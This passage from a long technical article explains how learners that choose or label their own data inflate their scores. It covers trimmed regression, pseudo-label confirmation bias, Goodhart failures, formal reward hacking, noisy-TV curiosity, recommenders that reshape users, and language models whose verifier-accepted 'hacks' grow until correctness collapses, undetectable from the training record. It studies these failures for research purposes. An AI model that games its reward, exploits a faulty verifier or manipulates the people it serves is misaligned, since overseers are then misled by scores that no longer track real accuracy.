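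The loop also may not find the best subset. Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026), in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance efficiently, and that the shortcut can stop far from the optimum. The estimator's attractive statistical properties hold for the global minimum but may not hold for a worse solution. FAST-LTS therefore starts from many small random subsets and, as *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* describes, applies the improvement step to each. Earlier exact methods could handle only about 100 cases and ten predictors. On simulated data with 5,000 cases and 20 predictors, Meng and colleagues' solver gets within 1% of a proven optimum in a minute.

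Even the exact optimum can give the learner the wrong answer. In the pool with two crossing lines, both slopes reach a residual sum of zero, so both are global minima. Someone who uses least trimmed squares assumes that most cases follow one relation and that the rest are contamination, which the model need not get right. A learner that trims its own training data usually cannot assume this, because the cases it drops are part of the population.

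Users of the method also correct the error estimate from the trimmed fit. According to its documentation, R's *ltsReg* function estimates the scale of the errors by multiplying the minimised objective by a consistency factor and a small-sample correction. With normal noise and half the cases kept, the residual variance must be multiplied by about seven. This would also correct the error estimate at the end of the returning loop on pure noise, where the slope has reached 0 but the residual variance in the selected sample is still 0.14 instead of 1.

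### When the learner also supplies the labels

When the loop uses self-training, it can also fail because the learner trains on its own pseudo-labels. This problem is known as *confirmation bias*, which Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) define in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels predicted by the network. Training on a wrong label makes the network more confident in it, which makes the network harder to correct.

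The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained briefly on the images with true labels, then on all the images. For images without true labels, it used its own predicted class probabilities as labels and updated them after every pass through the data. This naive version misclassified 11.40% of the validation images when it had 4,000 true labels and 52.44% when it had 500. It also reached high accuracy on its training labels, most of which were its own predictions.

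Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, which discourages extreme confidence. It reduced the errors to 7.16% with 4,000 labels and 32.10% with 500. The second guarantees a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch. With only 500 true labels, an ordinary batch of 100 images contains about one of them, so the network trains almost entirely on its own predictions. Adding this minimum to mixup cut the error with 500 labels to 13.68%. With their full set of remedies, self-training matched or beat the best methods of the time on several image collections, so the loop can be useful if something keeps the network's predictions consistent with the true labels.

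These networks kept every image and could revise every pseudo-label after each pass. Their errors still persisted, while those of the returning loop on pure noise disappeared, because the networks are more flexible models. A straight line cannot pass through every point in the band, so each refit misses some of the points in its sample, and those misses change the next selection. A large network can reproduce almost any set of labels. Once it has fitted its pseudo-labels closely, its next predictions mostly repeat them, so a wrong labelling can persist as easily as a right one.

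*CLS* (2022) describes a similar problem in methods that train a network to match a running average of its own earlier versions, which can make misclassifications irreversible. *Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (2022) attributes the build-up of errors to having a model label the data it trained on. Its method splits the unlabelled data into two halves and alternates between them, so a model trained on one half labels the other. Training restarts from random weights each round.

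*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) finds that pseudo-label accuracy drops abruptly, not in proportion, as true labels become scarce. It suggests that most of the damage happens early in training, when the model makes the most mistakes. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports that performance typically levels off after a few rounds because repeated overfitting to wrong labels stops the labels from improving.

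A lower training score can be a good sign in these systems. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) trains a "student" network on pseudo-labels from a "teacher" network, and the student's training accuracy measures how often it agrees with the teacher. Both networks had lower training accuracy than an ordinary supervised network, which the paper interprets as avoiding the premature convergence behind confirmation bias. The training curves fit that interpretation but do not show that the lower agreement caused the benefit.

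### When the loop settles

Self-training and active learning had mostly separate theories until Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer (2024), in *Reciprocal Learning*, described them with one set of equations. Their framework also covers bandit algorithms, which learn from the results of the actions they choose. At its centre is the *sample adaptation function* f, a selection rule that takes the current model and the current sample and returns the next sample:

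$$P_t=f(\theta_{t-1},P_{t-1}),\qquad \theta_t=\text{the model that best fits }P_t$$

Here P stands for the sample and θ for the parameters of the model. The loop has converged when neither changes any more.

The proof of convergence relies on a *contraction*, a rule that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion each time it is applied. A contraction has exactly one resting point, and applying the rule repeatedly leads to it from any starting point. To apply this idea to samples, Rodemann and colleagues measure how far apart they are with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one sample into the other.

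Suppose two versions of the loop differ by one unit in total, counting both model and sample, and that their next samples then differ by at most L. Refitting turns this into a difference between the models of at most Lβ/γ. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. Adding the two differences gives L(1 + β/γ), so the loop contracts if

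$$L<\frac{1}{1+\beta/\gamma}$$

If β/γ is 4, for example, L has to be below 0.2. With L at 0.15, the distance to the resting point falls each round to at most three quarters of what it was, and after ten rounds it is less than 6% of the starting distance.

A learner that always picks the single highest-scoring case may have no such L. When two very different cases are almost tied, a tiny change in the model can switch the choice from one to the other, which changes the sample a lot. Hard labels cause the same problem, since a predicted probability that rises from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a "no" into a "yes".

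Rodemann and colleagues remove the jumps in two ways. The learner can draw cases at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, so that a small change in the model changes the probabilities only slightly. Or it can add to the score a term that does not depend on the model, which makes the choice less sensitive to small changes in the model. For yes-or-no outcomes, they prove that either method gives a finite L if the labels are probabilities instead of definite answers. L must still be small enough to satisfy the inequality, which randomising does not guarantee.

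Their convergence theorem also requires the learner to remove old cases as it adds new ones. They call a learner that only adds cases "greedy", a narrower meaning than the word usually has, and prove that it never converges. This result follows partly from their definition of convergence, which requires the sample size to settle too, so a learner whose sample keeps growing doesn't converge even if its model has stopped changing.

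The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The returning loop on pure noise uses hard, deterministic selection and still settles at the right slope. This is because in a very large pool, a small change in the line exchanges only a few points at the edge of the band. The pool with two crossing lines has two resting points, so no contraction argument could apply to it. The theorem also doesn't apply to most modern neural networks, since it requires a loss with a single, well-curved minimum.

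Rodemann and colleagues also prove that the resting point lies close to an optimum, which they define as the combination of model and sample with the lowest loss on the data the model itself brings about. A learner could score perfectly by this standard by collecting only cases it already predicts well. Rodemann and Bailie (2025) remark in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* that, when an algorithm can keep changing its data, "convergence to an optimal solution comes as little surprise".

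A loop that meets the conditions ends at the same resting point whatever sample it began with. In self-training, this means the final model is the same whether the original labels were right or wrong, because the loop eventually replaces the original data.

### How far the sample can drift

Rodemann and Bailie ask how much worse the model can do in the population than on its final sample. They begin with a random sample and bound two distances. One is the distance A between the population and that initial sample, which shrinks as the sample grows. The other is the distortion B, the distance between the initial sample and the one the learner has after T rounds. The final sample can be no farther from the population than A + B. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most K, then

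$$\text{population loss}-\text{in-sample loss}\;\le\;K\,(A+B)$$

The left-hand side is optimism, measured in loss rather than R-squared.

The limit on B comes from following the loop round by round. If the first round changes m of the n cases, it can move the sample by at most (m/n)D, where D is the greatest possible distance between two data points. If every later round changes the sample by at most q times as much as the round before, then

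$$B\le \frac{m}{n}\,D\,\left(1+q+q^2+\dots+q^{T-1}\right)$$

This calculation does not depend on whether the new cases are typical or correctly labeled. It assumes that the initial sample is random, the data lie in a bounded space, K is finite, and the selection rule responds smoothly enough for q to exist. Unlike the earlier convergence theorem, the bound does not need a well-curved loss, so it can apply to neural networks.

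Their worked example is a model that predicts which oil and gas pipelines will fail from two features, such as age and pressure. It starts with 10,000 labelled pipelines and adds one pseudo-labelled pipeline per round, with q assumed to be 9,999/10,000. After 100 rounds, with 95% confidence, the population loss exceeds the in-sample loss by at most

$$0.1633+0.0154\approx 0.179$$

where 0.1633 covers the initial sampling error and 0.0154 the distortion. The bound holds for all rounds at once, so the user can turn it into a stopping rule. To keep the guaranteed gap at or below 0.2, the learner must stop before round 240.

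The guarantee is loose. In this example the loss can only range from about 0.37 to 1.17, and a model that gives every pipeline a 50% chance of failing has a loss of 0.69. A gap of 0.2 is more than 60% of the difference between that uninformative model and the best possible one. Over more rounds, the distortion term approaches 1.55, nearly twice the range of the loss, and after about 5,300 rounds the bound no longer rules anything out. Most of the gap allowed at the recommended stopping point comes from the initial term, which is 0.16 and unrelated to self-selection. Halving that term would take eight times as many pipelines. With a fresh random holdout of 1,000 pipelines, a standard inequality would bound a finished model's population loss at about 0.03 above its holdout loss, with the same confidence.

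Much of the looseness comes from assuming nothing about the new data. The bound adds the two distances as if the learner always moved its sample farther from the population, but an active learner that receives correct labels may move it closer. Rodemann and Bailie present their result as a baseline for cases where stronger assumptions would be hard to defend. They can tighten the bound for methods that change only the labels, because D then covers only the range of the labels. For labels of 0 and 1 with two features, as in the pipeline example, this would reduce D from 1.73 to 1.

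The useful guarantees on distortion are for loops that stop early. If a loop runs until it converges, and every possible initial sample leads to the same resting point, some of those samples must lie at least D/2 away from that point. Any limit on distortion that covers all of them must therefore be at least D/2, however slowly the learner changes its data.

Rodemann and Bailie also give a bound that does not depend on q. Each round, the user measures the current model's loss on the initial random sample and compares it with the first model's loss on the same sample. The bound's other terms account for sampling error and model flexibility, and they do not grow with the number of rounds. The check takes one extra evaluation per round and no refitting, and the bound can improve if the learner corrects an earlier mistake. On pure noise, the check would expose the error immediately, because the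 line with slope 0.75 does worse on the original pool than a flat line. But the check requires the original random sample, and the learner that deletes its rejected points has discarded half of that sample by the end of the first round.

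## When the inflated score is also the reward

In the loops so far, the learner kept the points nearest to a line and reported R-squared, but that score had no effect on which points it kept next. Suppose instead that a training process adjusts the selection rule in whatever way raises the score.

In the earlier pool of pure noise, suppose a rule keeps the points nearest to y = x, and training can change only the share it keeps. The reward is the in-sample R-squared, which is 0 when the rule keeps every point, 0.05 when it keeps the nearest 90%, 0.56 for the nearest half and 0.87 for the nearest quarter, so training will keep reducing the share. The population R-squared is the negative of the in-sample value, so every gain in the reward is an equal loss in accuracy. Training on the score therefore moves toward the rules that overstate accuracy the most.

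### What it means to say that a learner games its score

The mildest claim is that the score misled a designer. The evidence is a gap between the reported score and the score on a fresh holdout, along with a decision that relied on the reported score. The claim can hold even if nothing was trained on the score.

A stronger claim is that training favours selection rules that inflate the score, even though nothing in the system intends this. Testing it requires two training runs that differ only in the reward, for example R-squared on the learner's own sample in the first and on a holdout in the second. If the claim is right, inflating rules should become more common in the first run. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goodness estimate biaser*, uses the term "pseudo-adversarial selection" for a related effect, in which an AI system's search finds ways around its designers' patches even though the system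 has no explicit goal of thwarting them.

The strongest claim is that the learner represents the score and aims at it. One test is to change how the score works and let the learner find out, without training it further. If it aims at the score, it should switch to whatever raises the new one, but if training has only shaped its behavior, it should keep doing what raised the old one. An inflated R-squared can't distinguish these two cases, even if the inflation grew throughout training.

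In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise performance, *revealed* to a learner if enough training would teach it that behaviour at above-chance rates, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. When the data are pure noise, rewarding in-sample R-squared creates an incentive to discard points, but that incentive stays hidden (present but not revealed) if the training process cannot vary the share of points it keeps. A learner's failure to pursue an incentive is weak evidence that the incentive is hidden, because the learner may lack capacity or training.

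### How well the kinds of Goodhart failure fit

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart failures into four kinds, and each resembles some route to an inflated R-squared.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest measure also selects for noise. This is the winner's curse, and it matches picking the best of many samples. In the simple model of regressional Goodhart, the goal still tends to rise with the measure, but by less than the measure does. With ten-point samples of pure noise, however, choosing from more samples made the fitted model worse, because the chance pattern that raises the score also tilts the fitted line.

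El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising a measure further no longer helps the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. Performance on a training set is one of their examples of a measure. If the gap between measure and goal is normally distributed and independent of the goal, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates fades extremely slowly. If large gaps are much more common, as in a power-law distribution, the correlation can turn negative. They suggest that even a measure with a correlation of 0.99 may then be unsafe for choosing anything more exclusive than the top 14%. The learner on pure noise gets the strong version for a different reason: its gap is not independent of the goal.

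*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal fails. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a simple polynomial that fits well where the data came from and badly further out. The nearest case here is the learner that fits a straight line to y = x³. Its R-squared is 0.60 when it fits the whole population. If it keeps only the middle half of x, its in-sample R-squared rises to 0.83, but that line's R-squared on the whole population is only 0.10. The resemblance is partial because this learner keeps data from the region where its approximation works, and the line fails on the cases it left out.

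*Causal* Goodhart involves an intervention. Its simplest form is metric manipulation, as when a teacher alters grades. Keeping the half of the pool with the smallest residuals from the true line is similar, because it raises R-squared without changing the slope. Usually, though, the choice of cases changes both the model and its score. Manheim and Garrabrant's distinction between selecting and intervening is also less clear here, because by selecting cases the learner sets the sample that determines both.

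*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be untrue, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A designer who rewards a learner for high in-sample R-squared is in the officials' position only if the learner aims at the reward. Otherwise, the outcome may look the same, but the training process causes it.

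### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that needs no intent. A policy is a rule for acting. Let J₁ be a policy's expected reward on the proxy and J₂ its expected true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

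To apply this to a learner that chooses its data, let each policy be a selection rule and the proxy be in-sample R-squared. The true reward is a low squared error in the population. Here are three rules for a very large pool in which y is x plus noise, each with variance 1:

| Selection rule | In-sample R-squared | In-sample squared error | Population squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
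| Half with the most extreme y | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Half with the least extreme y | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1.56 |

The most extreme half has a higher R-squared than the random half but also a higher population error, so the proxy is hackable. Comparing the random half with the half that has the smallest residuals from the true line would not prove this, because their population errors are the same and the definition of hackability requires the true reward to fall.

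Hackability is hard to avoid once a policy can randomise. Suppose three rules score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in sample and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 in the population, so both measures rank them in the same order. A learner that uses the best rule 60% of the time and the worst rule 40% of the time averages 0.56 in sample and 0.52 in the population. It beats the middle rule on the proxy but does worse on the goal. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomised policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

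They illustrate the finite case with a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. Rewarding the robot for only two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for only one is not, because cleaning that room would then earn more reward than cleaning both of the others.

They acknowledge that the definition is strict. One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the reversal, and the one in the table raises squared error by only 0.09. They suggest that a looser version could ignore differences below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the random and most extreme halves would no longer count as a reversal. On pure noise, though, the half nearest to y = x and a random half still would, because choosing the nearest half raises the error by 0.56. The definition also doesn't include how likely training is to reach the bad policy, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked.

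### Rewarding low error

A designer could reward low squared error on the selected sample instead of high R-squared. Of the three rules in the table, the one that scores best then keeps the half of the pool with the least extreme outcomes, which vary so little that a nearly flat line predicts them well. The fitted slope is 0.25 instead of 1, and the model predicts the population worst of the three. R-squared discourages this rule because it compares the error with the variance of the outcomes.

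A learner that controls its own inputs can go much further by making them easy to predict. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that rewrites observations using any program the agent supplies. Their prediction-seeking agent earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly. They argue that it will program the box to produce a predictable sequence. The agent only has to learn that the box exists, which takes fewer mistakes than learning how the world works.

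A reward-seeking agent would use the box too, but it could set its reward to the maximum and leave its other observations alone, whereas the prediction-seeking agent has to replace its observations of the world to score well. Ring and Orseau expect only a knowledge-seeking agent to avoid constant use of the box. That agent gains when observations rule out hypotheses, and observations it wrote itself rule out very few. These are informal arguments about idealised agents with unlimited computation.

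#### The dark room problem

Psychologists and philosophers have argued over a version of this problem in humans. *Predictive processing* theories hold that the mind mainly aims to minimise prediction error. A dark, empty room offers almost nothing to mispredict, so it is unclear why anyone would leave. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, describe staying there as a way to "hack" error minimisation. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein to note that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, so the theory still has to explain why minimising error would make a hungry person get up and eat.

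One reply is that surprise depends on what the agent expects. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a dialogue in which Friston distinguishes the entropy of sensations, H(s), from their entropy given the agent's model, H(s|m). A dark room has a low H(s), but an animal that evolved to expect a rich environment will find it surprising and leave, while a cave-dwelling species will stay. Thornton worries that with no limits on what the model may expect, the free-energy principle becomes true by definition. Sun and Firestone make the same objection by comparing the principle to behaviourism. B. F. Skinner explained unrewarded behaviour by "self-reinforcement", and Noam Chomsky objected that such a term could explain anything.

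Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, reply that an agent has to minimise error over the long run, and exploring now may improve its later predictions. They formalise this as *expected free energy*, which includes a term for the information an action is expected to yield. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, appeal instead to optimistic predictions. For example, an agent confidently expects to have adequate blood sugar and acts to make that true.

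In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that it meets every bodily expectation, and doubt that anyone would stay even then. They argue that if optimism also covers hikes and friends, the theory has reintroduced desires under another name. They also ask about pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch, but the theory seems to imply that they should drink more to make the prediction come true. Seth and colleagues also do not specify how long "the long run" is. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) defends the model-relative reply but also rejects the appeal to optimism, because an agent that seeks out dark rooms would be "optimistic" in the same sense.

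The dispute about humans is still open, but an artificial learner is easier to assess because its designer sets the reward. Friston's reply protects such a learner only if something holds its expectations fixed. If it can revise its model to suit its data, it will come to expect the dark room. The long-run reply works if the learner is also rewarded for gaining information, or if it must eventually predict cases it did not choose. Without either, a learner that can stay in the room forever also minimises its long-run error by staying.

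### Rewarding high error, and rewarding progress

A learner rewarded for high prediction error seeks out things it cannot predict. Random noise never becomes predictable, so it keeps producing reward. This is the *noisy-TV problem*, named after a screen that shows random images. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that even an agent with a perfect model would seek the most random transitions, and that a predictable world causes the same problem if the agent's model is too simple for it. Adding a noisy TV to a maze drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

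One attempted fix measures error only on features of the world that the agent can influence. This fails if one of the agent's actions changes the picture on the screen, because the screen is then something the agent can influence. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this case and calls watching the screen a reward-hacking policy. It notes that a designer could instead reward changes in the error as the agent moves around, so that the agent gains reward when it turns toward the screen and loses the same amount when it turns away.

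The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber met both the idea and the problem early. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the original formulation of curiosity, in 1991, rewarded prediction error directly, and the first proposed solution to the noisy-TV problem was to reward errors that shrink over time. This is *learning progress*:

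$$\text{reward}=\text{error before training}-\text{error after training}$$

In a dark room both errors are close to zero, and in front of a noisy TV both stay high, so neither place stays rewarding for long. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares rewards of this kind in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells are predictable, and the other half show 200 black-or-white pixels that are randomly redrawn on every visit. Even the best possible prediction of these pixels has an error of about 7.07, so an agent rewarded for error receives about 7 per visit indefinitely. The experiment scores each method by its model's error on the 450 predictable cells, regardless of where the agent spent its time.

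Learning progress can still be a misleading reward when the learner decides where to measure it. The learner might let one skill lapse while it practises another, then return to the first and be rewarded for relearning it. It loses no reward for the lapse if nobody measures the skill in the meantime, which is one reason for theoretical work on scoring progress against a fixed audit. Measured progress is also noisy because it is the difference between two error estimates. If these are independent and have equal variance, their difference has twice that variance. A learner that compares many sources of data and picks the one with the highest measured progress is therefore exposed to the winner's curse, and can pick a noisy screen by chance.

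### Learners that change the population

So far the learner has changed which cases it sees while the population has stayed the same. A deployed system can also change the population, which Krueger and colleagues call *auto-induced distributional shift*. A news recommender, for example, can improve its accuracy by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. The shift can also be good, as when a collision warning changes its own data by preventing crashes.

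They built small "unit tests" to find out which training methods reveal the incentive to cause such shifts. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, this adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on that number and removes all the variance from the other on the next step. Ordinary gradient descent almost never exploits this, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, not the error on the next step.

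Adding an outer training loop changed the result. In *population-based training*, many learners train in parallel, and at intervals copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%. Learners that happen to predict above 0.5 get an easier task, so they score better and are copied. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, even though the loss function had not changed and no individual learner had begun to plan ahead.

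The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains 0.5 now and loses 1 on the next step. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should therefore defect, and without the outer loop these agents do. With population-based training, they often learned to cooperate, which counts as failure here because they are investing in their own future conditions. This sometimes happened even when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raises its current reward. A control experiment supports this explanation. With no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

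Their recommender simulation is closer to real use. Showing an article increases that type of user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see visit more often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Often only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The simulation produces some drift under any training method, but population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that, it caused less.

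A fresh holdout drawn from the current users would not expose this kind of gaming. The recommender predicts those users well, so its optimism may be close to zero. An evaluator would have to compare the current users with the original ones to detect the gaming. Causal Goodhart fits best here, because the learner has intervened on the world and not just on its sample.

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the baseline in most settings, although cooperation still sometimes reached 20% with ten agents and an outer loop after every step. It did not work well in the recommender simulation.

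### When accepted answers and hacks rise together

A language model that trains on its own answers has a similar feedback loop, even if the task stays fixed. An automatic verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes accepted answers more likely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse the case where the verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

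Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 60%, correct answers fall from 40% to 32%, although the reward has gone up throughout. In general, correctness falls while reward rises when

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift toward hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

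Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the model generalises. For each group of answers, let s be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest. With G for correct answers, H for hacks and N for rejected answers, the hacked share grows if and only if

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, in which case it counteracts hacking. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q. If the hacked share grows, hacks contribute more to the next update, which can increase their share further. In a small simulation, correctness rose when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell throughout when they began as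 50%.

The training record may not show this. Moya and colleagues compare a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are hacks. If the verifier is the same in both, the rewards, the updates and the rest of the record are also the same, so a monitor that uses only the record cannot tell the two worlds apart. The analysis assumes a fixed verifier and idealised, continuous training. The growth condition may also hold at one moment and fail at the next.

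They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the answers were correct and 30% were hacks. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows how far the loop can run, but because the researchers planted both the hint and the first hacks, it doesn't measure how often the loop starts unaided. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the answers were correct.

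## Experiments with models that write their own tasks and answers

The verifier in the digit experiment was faulty, but training could not change it because it was a fixed program. Some recent methods for training language models use no verifier and instead reward answers based on the model's own answers. Others also have the model write the questions. Researchers have tested both kinds of training on problems with known answers, so they can measure how far the reward diverges from actual accuracy.

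### Rewarding agreement

Models most often make their own labels by majority vote. The model writes many solutions to each question, and a program extracts the final answer from each one. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. A small update makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the model then moves on to the next batch of questions.

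Suppose a model attempts a puzzle 32 times. Its answer is 42 in 14 attempts, 36 in 10, and scattered values in the other 8. If each attempt earns a reward of 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 14/32, or 0.44, whatever the correct answer is. The method relies on a model's most common answer being right more often than a single answer, which makes agreement a reasonable proxy for correctness at the start.

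Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied this reward to a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model. They trained it on three sets of competition-style problems and tested it on other competitions. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy with all three training sets, and with two of them it matched training with correct answers. With the third and hardest, a collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about three quarters of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

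The reward jumped at the same moment. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward, because solutions with the same final answer always agree.

Shafayat and colleagues then trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. In one run they ranked problems by how often the original model answered correctly. In the other they ranked them by the share of the model's answers that matched its most common answer, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Neither run collapsed in three passes through the data. At their usual batch size that is about 1,090 updates, well past the point where problems had appeared in training on the full set. They say in one part of the paper that the collapse was prevented and in another that it was delayed, but the runs were too short to show which is right.

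The second selection method keeps the questions that the model already answers consistently, much like keeping the points nearest to a fitted line. It helped here, probably because the model's most frequent answers to easy questions are usually correct.

### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the early gains and the later collapse by what they call *sharpening*. Let p be the probability that the model gives its commonest answer to a question. Training balances the reward against a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of the commonest answer by a constant:

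$$\frac{p_{\text{next}}}{1-p_{\text{next}}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A real update moves p only part of the way to 1. But if every update raises p and the most common answer stays the same, p approaches 1.

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time, and that each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer. After four rounds, the model gives that wrong answer 91% of the time, so the average reward has risen from 0.40 to 0.91 while accuracy has fallen from 0.35 to 0.05. If the most common answer had been right, the same four rounds would have raised accuracy from 0.40 to 0.91.

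This resembles the pure-noise loop that deletes its rejected points. The model samples each round's answers from its own current distribution, so answers that lost the last vote are less common in the next one.

He et al. trained a small model on DAPO with five rewards that use only the model's own outputs: majority voting and four measures of the model's confidence. They tuned each reward separately. In nearly all settings accuracy rose and then fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 updates. How the model failed depended on the reward. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in a solution, which favours short solutions, and the model's answers became too brief. Two others favoured low average uncertainty per word, and the model began to repeat itself. Accuracy under majority voting was among the slowest to decline.

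They also trained the model on 25 questions one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of an answer that was already right or wrong. In the other three, training changed whether its preferred answer was correct.

Sharpening also removes correct answers that the model gives only occasionally. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model directly on test questions, using majority votes in place of the correct answers. On one set of competition problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 17.5% to 21.1%, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts fell from 49.4% to 31.3%.

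### One answer for every question

A collapsed model gives the same answer to every question, whereas sharpening each question separately would lead it to settle on a different fixed answer for each. Ye and colleagues attribute the shared answer to parameters that all questions share. In their simplified analysis, the score of a possible answer has one part that depends on the question and one that does not. When an answer wins many votes in a batch, the update raises the second part. This makes the answer slightly more likely on every other question too, so it wins more votes.

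A fully collapsed model also stops learning, because the size of an update depends on differences in reward between solutions to the same question, and these differences disappear when all the solutions agree.

Their measurements fit this account. As accuracy collapsed, the model gave fewer different final answers in each batch, until it gave the same answer across whole batches. The probabilities of the words in the final answer had moved much further from the original model's than those of the words in the reasoning.

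They then computed the reward from agreement as before, but blocked the updates from acting directly on the words of the final answer. Training remained stable for ten passes through the data, while ordinary majority voting ended near zero accuracy. When they let the blocked updates through at a quarter of their strength, training was still stable, but at three quarters it collapsed quickly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their full method, which also refines how the votes are counted, averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks. Training on correct answers gave 43.9%, and the best checkpoint of ordinary majority voting gave 41.4%.

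Restoring the blocked updates brings the collapse back, which is good evidence that collapse happens mainly through the final answer. Blocking them does not make the votes more accurate, so training still rewards the reasoning that led to a confident but wrong majority.

### Small sets of questions and useful wrong votes

He and colleagues also found that majority voting did not collapse when the training set was small. They trained on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 questions, for 600 updates each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 questions, the votes soon became nearly unanimous, but accuracy on other problems did not fall. The researchers suggest that the model had adjusted to a few particular questions without changing its general behaviour. By their measure, it had moved about half as far from the original model as the one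 trained on 512 questions.

They then picked 32 questions on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. Early in training, the majority answer became correct on a few of these questions, but after 100 updates it was wrong on all 32. Accuracy on two other sets of competition problems still improved.

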